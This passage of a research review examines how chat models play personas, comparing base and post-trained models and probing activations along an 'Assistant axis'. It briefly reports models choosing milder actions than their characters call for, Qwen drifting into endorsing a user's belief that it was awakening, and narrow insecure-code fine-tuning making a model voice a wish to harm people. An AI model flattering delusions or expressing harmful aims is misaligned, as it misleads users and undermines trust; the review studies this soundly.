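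Some of the stalling probably comes from the rules of the simulation. Of the 240 replays, 118 ended in a standstill, but another 102 ran out of rounds or time while the story was still moving. The prompt also told the models that "Caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" if the character would behave that way, and never to add drama for its own sake. The characters had no reason to bring the story to an end, unlike an author, who knows it needs one. Having people improvise the same parts under the same rules would show how much of the stalling comes from the models.

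The stories' lack of progress was not due to the personas. When GPT-5.5 played without them, it achieved no goals in any of the 40 replays, and the central tension ended even further from resolution.

The replays were also generally colder and darker than the originals, mainly because the Chinese scripts end happily and the replays never reached those endings. A cheerful Assistant doesn't seem to be making the characters nicer. Their relationships mostly stayed as they were.

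### How cautious the models are

*ANIMASK* concludes that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. The table shows how often actions matched the label the persona called for, across all six models. The last column is the remainder after subtracting matching and weaker actions. All figures are percentages.

| Label called for | Share of decisions | Matched, with persona | Matched, without persona | Weaker, with persona | Stronger, with persona |
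|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5 | 67 | 59 | 0 | 33 |
| Hold | 6.8 | 69 | 66 | 3 | 28 |
| Press | 52.9 | 86 | 80 | 3 | 11 |
| Oppose | 18.3 | 85 | 70 | 8 | 7 |
| Cross | 17.5 | 80 | 66 | 20 | 0 |

When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, far more often than for any other label. GPT-5.5 crossed the line least often, in 64% of these cases, while the other models did so in 79% to 87%. The models often crossed the line even without the persona.

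The scale also makes the models look cautious here, because crossing a line is the strongest label and any mismatch must be a weaker action. At the other end of the scale, characters who should have yielded did something stronger a third of the time. Over the whole table, characters were too forceful in about 10% of decisions and too mild in about 7%. This looks more like a pull toward the middle of the scale than a general reluctance to act.

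The models were more cautious without personas, choosing a weaker action than the persona called for in about one decision in six and a stronger one in one in ten. Adding the personas made actions stronger on average, and it raised the match rate most when the personas called for opposing someone or crossing a line. Personas therefore had the most influence where the characters most needed to differ from a cautious assistant, though they did not always change the models' behaviour enough.

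### What characters say and what they do

Lady Isolde's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, it said so in every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But in a situation that called for force, it backed down and made a more cautious choice, the same one it made without the persona.

The interviews took place at five points in each replay, and the answers never entered the story. Every model averaged between 87 and 96 on knowledge, relationships and traits. But a character's traits score was almost unrelated to its efficacy (rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09).

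That is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems. Most interview scores were close to the maximum, so there was little variation to correlate with anything, and some characters made only three decisions. Efficacy is also low for any character who resembles the model default, however well the model plays them. Adherence is a fairer comparison, but it gives no clear answer. Characters who failed the interviews kept to their personas less often than the others under GPT-5.5 (77% against 86%) but slightly more often under Gemini (87% against 83%).

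*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the gap more directly by giving 12 chat models a persona and comparing their questionnaire answers with their behaviour on tasks. An agreeable persona made the models describe themselves as much more agreeable, but had little or no consistent effect on whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. A self-controlled persona likewise changed their questionnaire answers but not how many cards they risked turning over in a gambling game. An agreeable person might still hold firm on a moral question, though, so some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks.

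Newer models do better when a trait clearly requires a particular action. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places one relevant trait among hundreds of other details about a person, then gives the model an everyday task that doesn't mention the trait. If the persona is vegan, for example, a program checks whether the model's restaurant order contains any animal products. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%.

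Huang and colleagues screened out tasks that a model could pass by guessing or by always picking the same option. A model might still order the chickpea curry without a persona, so running the same tasks without personas would show how much the persona adds.

They also found that models that give good answers in a survey don't always make the same choices elsewhere. In a matched set of 140 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 as survey questions but failed 37 of those when it had to use a desktop application. GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of the 119 it had passed as survey questions. Some of these failures may be mistakes in operating the software.

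A persona can have too much influence on a model's survey answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares real people's answers with those of models given descriptions of those people. The variation in answers that the descriptions couldn't explain was 0.81 for the people, 0.26 for Gemini and 0.15 for GPT-5-mini. People with similar descriptions still disagreed a great deal, while the models' answers depended mostly on the description.

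The gap may arise before a model acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that poker-playing models reliably took the action they had concluded was best, but their conclusions followed less reliably from their reasoning. A model playing Holmes might similarly describe him correctly as bold, decide on a cautious plan, and then carry it out.

### Changing the persona and nothing else

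Personas can have very large effects when researchers choose extreme ones. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases. Every run used the same case reports and risk assessments, and only the instructions for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy changed.

With no persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. The personas mostly affected timing, since even the avoidant chair intended to operate in 88% of runs.

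Those personas were written as rules of conduct, so the models may simply have been following orders. Bai, Zhang and Wang therefore wrote versions that described only personality. The autocratic chair now operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, so more than half of each effect remained. But the chairs stopped doing things that would violate good clinical practice:

| Conduct | No persona | Rules | Personality only |
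|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic chair's plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

A personality description was enough to make the chair hasty or hesitant, but not negligent. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the model limits a persona. The limit could come from safety training, but the descriptions also never mentioned fallback plans or families, and a hasty surgeon might well have a fallback plan.

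The surgery study also shows why repeated runs matter. With no persona, the first two runs of the same case produced different decisions 40% of the time. *ANIMASK*'s decisions may be more stable, but a single replay can't show whether they are.

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues gave eight models requests from real chat logs, with and without a professional role. Two versions of a request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Without the phrase, the model described a generic prediction method, but with it, the model warned that the fluids doctors normally give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

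Roles raised scores for expert depth and for completing the procedure in seven of the eight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fell slightly. But all eight became worse at following explicit instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. Their accuracy, as measured by a program, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Longer answers didn't explain the decline.

This is a large change in something post-training specifically teaches. Perhaps playing a role, such as a cardiologist, makes a model handle commas less accurately. Ji and colleagues could test this by adding a phrase of the same length that doesn't assign a role. If accuracy fell just as much, the role would not be the cause.

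A model's own habits can also show through every persona it plays. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, rotated five models through the same personas on a simulated social network. A classifier identified the model from the wording of a single post or comment 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it hadn't seen before. It picked the right persona out of 43 only 33% of the time, though that is far better than the 2% expected from guessing.

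When four models shared a network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post received, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comment counts measure how other agents responded rather than what the character decided. The personas also came from a social network for AI agents, so they were probably more alike than fictional characters such as Holmes and Lady Isolde.

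### What the results mean for each account

If a chat model is a simulator, it should be able to infer a character from the story so far. GPT-5.5 often did this without being given personas, which also helps explain why removing a persona for a single decision changed so little. A simulator of fiction should have finished more stories than GPT-5.5 did, but the prompt discouraged drama, so the stalled plots are weak evidence against the simulator view.

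A simulator with an output filter would be consistent with characters behaving more mildly than they should when the role calls for crossing a line. The filter would have to be loose, since characters crossed the line 80% of the time. But the label covers both lies and violence, so there could be a strict filter on violence alone that doesn't show in the average.

The surgery results fit the idea that the Assistant is playing a role. An actor with the Assistant's scruples might play a hasty surgeon but still keep a fallback plan. Ji and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because the same actor should have no trouble avoiding commas.

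If role-play is a taught skill, and the training examples rewarded what characters say more than what they decide, that would explain why models portray characters well in interviews but change their conduct less. A mechanism that selects personas would be hard to detect in any of these averages. To look for one, researchers would need to follow one character's decisions in order and check for a sudden, lasting switch to the model's default behaviour.

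The stalled stories don't support the view that the model has its own aims, because stalling a story serves no obvious goal. They don't rule it out either, since a model with its own aims might have no reason to interfere with a secretary's engagement.

The six models in *ANIMASK* come from six companies, yet their stories departed from the originals in much the same way. The cause could be similar post-training, similar pre-training text or the simulation they shared. No base model played a character, so the model default in *ANIMASK* is that of a chat model. To test whether post-training created this default, researchers could write the same frozen scenes as prose, have a base model continue them, and label what the characters do next.

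## Are base models better simulators than the chat models made from them?

Most of the experiments so far compared chat models with each other, or one chat model with and without a persona. Neither comparison can show what post-training changed. That requires a matched pair, meaning a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. The two have the same size, design and pre-training text, so if they imitate people differently, post-training is the likely cause.

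### Why role-play benchmarks leave base models out

Role-play benchmarks rarely include both a base model and the chat model made from it. *CRPO* (2026) is typical: it tests a new training method on CharacterBench and compares the results with those of specialised role-play models and general chat models such as Claude 4 Opus. *AdaMARP* (2026) does use a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only as the starting point for role-play training, and it recommends mixing in some general instruction data. So a good score on CharacterBench seems to depend partly on a general ability to follow instructions.

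Base models lack the chat models' ability to follow instructions, so a researcher has to give them a document that the character's words would naturally continue. To get a survey answer, for example, researchers write an interview transcript that breaks off after the label "PARTICIPANT:". To get a Reddit comment, they supply the thread so far and end with the username of the next person to speak. The chat model usually gets an instruction instead, so a fair study has to check whether the difference in prompts explains the result.

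Most studies of matched pairs also use experiments, surveys and online conversations rather than fiction. These record what real people did, so the score doesn't have to depend on a judge's idea of a good performance.

### Predicting what people chose

The largest comparison uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcripts and recorded the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. In one experiment, people pressed E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane", so a good simulator should expect this person to make more mistakes.

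The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log P(response | transcript so far)

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the actual response a probability of 0.8 would score 0.22 on it, and one that gave it 0.5 would score 0.69.

Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. If both models' errors followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen error from the chat model was larger than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

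The gap has grown, though. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. Marks and colleagues were unsure whether their account of the Assistant would hold as post-training became more intensive. This trend is a reason to share that doubt, although it comes from only one model family.

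Post-training changed which response the models predicted, as well as how confidently they predicted it. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on the experiments with a fixed set of choices, and overconfidence alone would not explain that. Suppose a participant presses E 70% of the time. A base model that gives E a probability of 0.7 will average an NLL of 0.61, while an overconfident chat model that gives it 0.99 will average 1.39. Yet both predict E, so both will be right 70% of the time.

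The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. For the main results, the researchers gave every model plain transcripts, because the instruction-tuned models did even worse with transcripts in the usual chat format.

Binz and colleagues then added personas by placing a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and diagnoses. This barely helped either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a particular person from a list of facts, though the transcript already contains that person's earlier responses, which may predict the next key press better than their nationality does.

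Whether further training makes a model a worse imitator depends on what the training teaches. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers trained further on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. It predicted people better than its base model did on experiments it had not seen in training, with an average d of 0.28.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and the chat model made from it by ordinary post-training. They tested the pairs on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games such as bargaining and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model did better about five times as often as the chat model whether both got plain text or both got the chat format, which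 the base model had never been trained on. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to be selfish, made little difference.

The result reversed for one-round games, where chat models won 4.1 times as often as they lost, and for choices between lotteries, where they won 2.2 times as often as they lost. It also reversed in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training teaches models to expect what people approve of or what theory recommends. That works well enough before the players have interacted. By round six, a player may be retaliating for what happened in round five, and the base model is better at predicting that.

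A bias toward sensible behaviour would produce this pattern, but general damage from post-training would not. The same bias could make a chat model play villains as too reasonable.

### Answering as a person and describing a population

To find out what Americans think about inequality, a researcher can either have a model answer as one participant a hundred times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of Americans would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the first method emulation and the second estimation. They tested both with three matched pairs on 59 questions from a 2019 survey about the economy, for the general public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants.

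They measured errors with total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions:

TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

H(i) is the share of people who chose option i, and M(i) is the share of the model's answers that were option i. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no. If the model answers yes every time, the TVD is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of its answers would have to change to match the people's. A model that picks at random, splitting its answers evenly, has a TVD of only 0.1.

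The table shows average errors, so lower is better. The last column uses Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are, so predicting "a little" instead of "a lot" is a smaller error than predicting "not at all".

| Model | Estimation, TVD | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
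| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | – | – |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Base models were much better at answering as individuals, and post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentages. The difference was clearest in the 32B chat model. It estimated the split in Americans' opinions fairly well, with an error of 0.185, but when it answered as Americans one at a time, its answers didn't reproduce that split, and the error was 0.427.

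The base models beat the chat models, but by TVD they were still about as far from the real answers as an even split across the options would be. They did beat the even split on Wasserstein distance, so their answers tended to fall near the right options. The LLM judge that sorted the free-text answers into the survey's categories also could not use 13% to 21% of what the base models wrote.

Still, when two groups of real people disagreed more, the base models' simulations of them usually did too (correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models). The base models understated the differences between groups, at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them, exaggerating Republicans' views, for example. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest second-order simulation as a possible cause, but they also allow that post-training may reduce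 variety without involving a persona.

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will do well on questions where people agree. If 95% of people say yes, always answering yes gives a total variation distance (TVD) of only 0.05. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 13 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and opinion surveys. Its score is 100 for matching people's answers perfectly and 0 for predicting an even split. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and became a loss when disagreement passed about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). On a two-option question, 0.8 is a 76–24 split.

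However, SimBench tested the two kinds of model differently: Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but had the chat models state percentages. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, the chat models were estimating, which is what they do best, yet they still did worse than the base models on the questions that divided people most. Hu and colleagues calculate that tuning directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably through better instruction following, but lowered them by 1.74 points by making the predicted answers less spread out.

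Post-training seems to preserve what models know about real populations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models know the distribution of characteristics in these populations, and in every model family the instruction-tuned version did at least as well as the base model.

### Why a base model has many voices

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a theoretical reason to expect base models to be the better imitators. They describe a base model as a persona mixture model:

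P(u | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(u | c, z)

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next thing somebody says, and z is the kind of person speaking, including their mood and goals. The model isn't given z, so it has to weigh each possible kind of speaker by how likely it is. Suppose a comment in a thread about a video game is 60% likely to come from a frustrated beginner and 40% likely to come from a veteran. If beginners complain 80% of the time and veterans 10%, the chance of a complaint is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training fixes the personality part of z, so the model speaks with the same personality in every conversation.

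Andreas tested this idea with the toy encyclopedia, and Kang and colleagues tested it on real conversations by having matched pairs continue 1,024 Reddit threads, eight times each. The table shows the three larger pairs. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, so a perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The fourth column estimates how many of the eight continuations differ in meaning. MAUVE compares the whole set of model comments with the human ones, and a score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

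| Model | Perplexity, human comments | Perplexity, its own comments | Distinct continuations | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

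A perfect imitator would predict its own comments about as well as it predicts people's. The base models predicted their own somewhat less well, so Kang and colleagues' description, "near-parity", is a little generous. The post-trained Qwen models are much further from parity in the other direction, with their own writing almost entirely predictable to them and people's writing hard to predict. Post-training did far less damage to Mistral than to Qwen, so the damage depends a good deal on the developer's post-training method.

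One example comes from a trip-planning task. The traveller has a private list of wishes, and the other speaker opens by asking how they are. The real person said they were fine, and so did the base model. The instruction-tuned model said it was good, then asked for places that were careful about COVID and had outdoor seating. Across the models tested, the instruction-tuned travellers expressed three to seven times as many wishes per message as people did. It would be hard to penalise this with most of the role-play benchmarks, since every wish was on the character's list.

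In conversations about booking restaurants and finding attractions, however, both instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher on MAUVE than their base models. Perhaps speakers with a simple goal are easier to simulate.

Base models also have weaknesses, such as wandering off topic and losing track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore built tandem models, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a chat model picks one without changing a word. When Qwen3 14B chose among its base model's comments, MAUVE on Reddit was 0.92, compared with 0.73 when it chose among comments it had written itself. So the chat model could choose human-sounding comments when the base model wrote the candidates.

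A base model can also hold a particular persona if the document describes one fully enough. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave base models long life stories that base models had generated in simulated interviews. The characters divided money with members of their own political party and the rival one. In one human study, Democrats favoured their own side by 0.66 and Republicans by 0.65. With life stories, Qwen2.5 72B produced gaps of 0.72 for Democrats and 0.73 for Republicans. With only a list of demographic answers, the gaps were 1.66 and 0.26.

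The life stories didn't give the best results on every measure, but they suggest why Binz and colleagues' short interviews achieved so little. A party's averages are also easier to match than one person's key presses, though.

### How much variety post-training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. They generated 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks. After the final stage, the instruction-tuned version kept 34% of the base model's variety in meaning and the reasoning version kept 38%.

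The two versions lost variety at different points. The reasoning model lost 62% in its first stage, when it learned to imitate worked solutions from only two other models. The instruction-tuned model, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in preference training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93% intact. This is surprising if one expects reinforcement learning to end the simulation, as janus's argument about base models might suggest. But a model could keep its variety and still have aims, and those training runs were short by current standards.

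For story writing, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while the post-trained models' attempts amounted to about 2.6. The post-trained models used a wider vocabulary, so they were telling much the same story in different words. An LLM judge still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is a real case of the problem in the Holmes example, where a model that always has Holmes waive his fee can get full marks while misrepresenting how often he does so.

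*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger base models produced more varied output than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models produced less varied output. Variety also fell as the number of post-training examples increased. The paper's explanation is that a larger model can fit the narrow set of post-training examples more closely.

Role-play also depends on working out from a few samples what somebody is like. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models several answers from one person, or several draws from one unknown source, and tested how well they predicted the next. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, again with examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24. So the chat models could still learn from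 examples in general, but they had more trouble letting the examples override their own expectations.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained the same base models on many such sets of varied answers. On tasks held out from training, the trained models usually matched the base models and sometimes beat them, which agrees with the result for Centaur.

### From survey respondents to Sherlock Holmes

In these comparisons, chat models predict plain transcripts of human behaviour less well than their base models do. This counts against the simplest version of the residual simulator, in which post-training picks a default character and leaves the underlying predictor unchanged, because the two models should then predict equally well. Sorensen and colleagues' result is also a problem for a subtler version, in which the chat model is still a predictor and differs only in starting with the assumption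 that it is writing as the Assistant. Several answers from a particular person should correct that assumption, but they often fail to.

Neither result shows that chat training removed the simulator. The loss on Psych-201 is small, and a chat model that can state how a population divides, or pick the most human-sounding of several replies, has clearly kept much of what it learned about people in pre-training. It may have lost some of its ability to act on that knowledge when speaking as one of them. A predictor whose expectations have become very hard to shift would produce these results, and so would an Assistant who knows people well but impersonates them badly. None of these studies tests whether the model has aims of its own.

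Simulating a survey respondent is also very different from playing Sherlock Holmes. A simulated respondent has to give one plausible answer, and the researcher cares about the spread over thousands of them. A model playing Holmes has to stay recognisable for an hour, keep his client's secrets and notice small details. Base models may well be worse at this because they tend to wander. Kang and colleagues also say that both base and chat models struggle to "unknow" facts that a persona shouldn't have. They report no measurements, but if they are right, post-training can't be the only reason that characters reveal knowledge they shouldn't have.

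These comparisons leave out the models that most people talk to, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base models behind their leading chat models. Only the companies can compare the two, so Claude Opus 4.6 appears in Grief-Albert and colleagues' table only as an estimator. The gap may be wider for frontier models, since in open pairs Shapira and colleagues found that the base models' advantage grew with size, and Binz and colleagues found that it grew with each generation of Qwen.

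## What do activations, and text outside the chat format, add?

The comparisons of base and chat models above looked only at the models' output and the probabilities behind it. Researchers have also examined activations, the numbers a network computes while it writes, and what a chat model writes when it isn't writing an assistant's reply.

### Reading a direction

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that share a quality, such as an angry speaker, often shift the point the same way, and that shift is a direction. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length 1 measures how far h lies along v:

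h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

If activations had only two numbers, the activation (3, 4) would have a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0). Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A direction v can correlate with a trait without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes, and check whether the text changes.

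### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped the characters that the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They used 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to represent each role as a point in activation space.

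They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the roles lined up along it in much the same way (correlations above 0.92). When a model answered as itself, its average activation lay about 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, this average was much nearer the middle.

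The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles. It is similar to the main direction of variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer.

The choice of roles must have affected this map, and a list with fewer ghosts and leviathans might have produced a different main direction. The map's directions also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the replies.

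The Assistant may not have a single location in activation space either. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a separate Assistant direction for each language. Similarity to the English direction averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little.

### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues steered the models while they played 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and economist. Without steering, the models usually took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

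When told "You are an economist," a model can respond as an AI with an economist's expertise or as a person with a birthplace, and steering its activations along one direction can switch it between the two. This resembles the difference between second-order simulation and producing a character directly. But the instruction is ambiguous, and steering may only change how the model interprets it.

The axis can also be used to measure drift without an LLM judge. Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant's end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for a checklist kept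 the model near the Assistant, while requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. The drift looks more like a response to the current text than a slow loss of character, although each user message also depended on the conversation so far.

To test whether the position affects what the model writes, Lu and colleagues set a floor, τ, under the projection:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection falls to 3, the formula adds 2 units of v, but it changes nothing when the projection is above 5. In one conversation, Qwen gradually began to endorse a user's belief that the model was awakening, and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with this floor on the projection, Qwen gave more cautious answers.

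### What the base model already has

If post-training only selects a character, the map of characters should exist before post-training. Gemma 2 27B is available as both a base and a chat model, so the analysis was repeated on the base model. Its first three directions of variation had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the points for each role were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.99.

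However, the base model only read answers that the chat model had written. Two networks with so much shared training should respond similarly to the same pirate's speech, so the result shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads them, but not that it would write them the same way or how likely it would be to choose each one. The figure of 0.99 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the points for *different* roles are, because activations from one network often share a large component. The comparison of directions is more informative because the researchers subtracted the average role first.

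A second experiment avoids the problem of borrowed text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, mostly to do with helpful humans, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

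Marks and colleagues cite broader evidence that chat models reuse what they learned in pre-training. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break each activation into a few parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the chat model made from it. In GPT-4o, a feature that controlled much of the bad behaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This supports Marks and colleagues' explanation of why training on insecure code makes a model express a wish to harm people.

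Features that a chat model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, in which case researchers will mostly find the reused ones, like someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Some features do appear only after post-training, though they made up less than 1% of the total in one study. Many of these concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a chat. Even this small share could matter a great deal, since a single feature can have a large effect on behaviour.

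Other evidence also suggests that post-training does more than select a character learned in pre-training. In *Story Imprinting*, some of the habits the Assistant acquired from the stories were arbitrary, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, and are unlikely to belong to any character from pre-training. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* describes a companion study in which chat models could recognise when they were generating their own text, but base models could not.

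### Looking for the Assistant behind a character

If the Assistant is playing Holmes, some trace of the Assistant should remain in the activations while Holmes speaks. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as itself, answered as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, or wrote stories about other characters. The table shows how often certain features were active.

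| Feature | Assistant | Role-play | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's habits, such as offering help (average) | 82% | 57% | 2% or less |
| Being a model made by Google | – | 11–68%, depending on the persona | 2% or less |
| Immersion in a character | 4% | 45–100%, depending on the persona | 100% |

The role-played characters kept features associated with the Assistant, while the story characters mostly lacked them. When the researchers suppressed two immersion features, the model wrote as if the Assistant were trying to tell a story or play a character. Random changes of similar size never made the Assistant appear. The main results held in Llama 3.1 8B.

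This is the most direct evidence for second-order simulation, but the settings differed in more than who was speaking. A teacher answering an upset user has good reason to offer help, while a character in a story isn't talking to the user. Some of the "Assistant" features may therefore appear whenever anyone replies to a person in distress. The feature for being Google's model is harder to explain this way. The role-played and story characters were also different people, so a better comparison would put the same teacher in both settings and have an upset pupil speak to her in the story. Danilov and colleagues leave open whether their personas are altered versions of the Assistant or separate speakers that share some of its mechanisms.

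If the contrast holds up, a chat model told to *be* Holmes may keep more of the Assistant persona than one told to write a story about him. Most role-play benchmarks tell the model to be the character, so they may be testing the setting where direct simulation is hardest to find.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* looked for the Assistant in a different way. Its author, Asvin G., had Llama 3.1 70B summarise news articles as 22 characters, including Holmes, a pirate and a dragon. The model then played each character again and judged whether it had written each summary. For the most distinctive characters, the best guide to these judgements was usually

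A = H(text, as the Assistant) − H(text, as the character),

where H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads. A pirate tended to claim a summary if the model found it easier to predict as the pirate than as the Assistant. Other characters rarely worked as well in the Assistant's place. The Assistant was among the best three of 23 choices for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. But the researcher calculated the Assistant's uncertainty in a separate run, so the result doesn't show that the model makes this comparison while playing a pirate.

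### Whether the model believes its character

A model playing Darwin may write that light travels through the ether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists. Researchers test whether the model also represents this as true with a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black scaled a probe so that false statements had an average score of 0 and true ones 1. They applied it to Llama 3.3 70B playing 15 people or types of people from the past.

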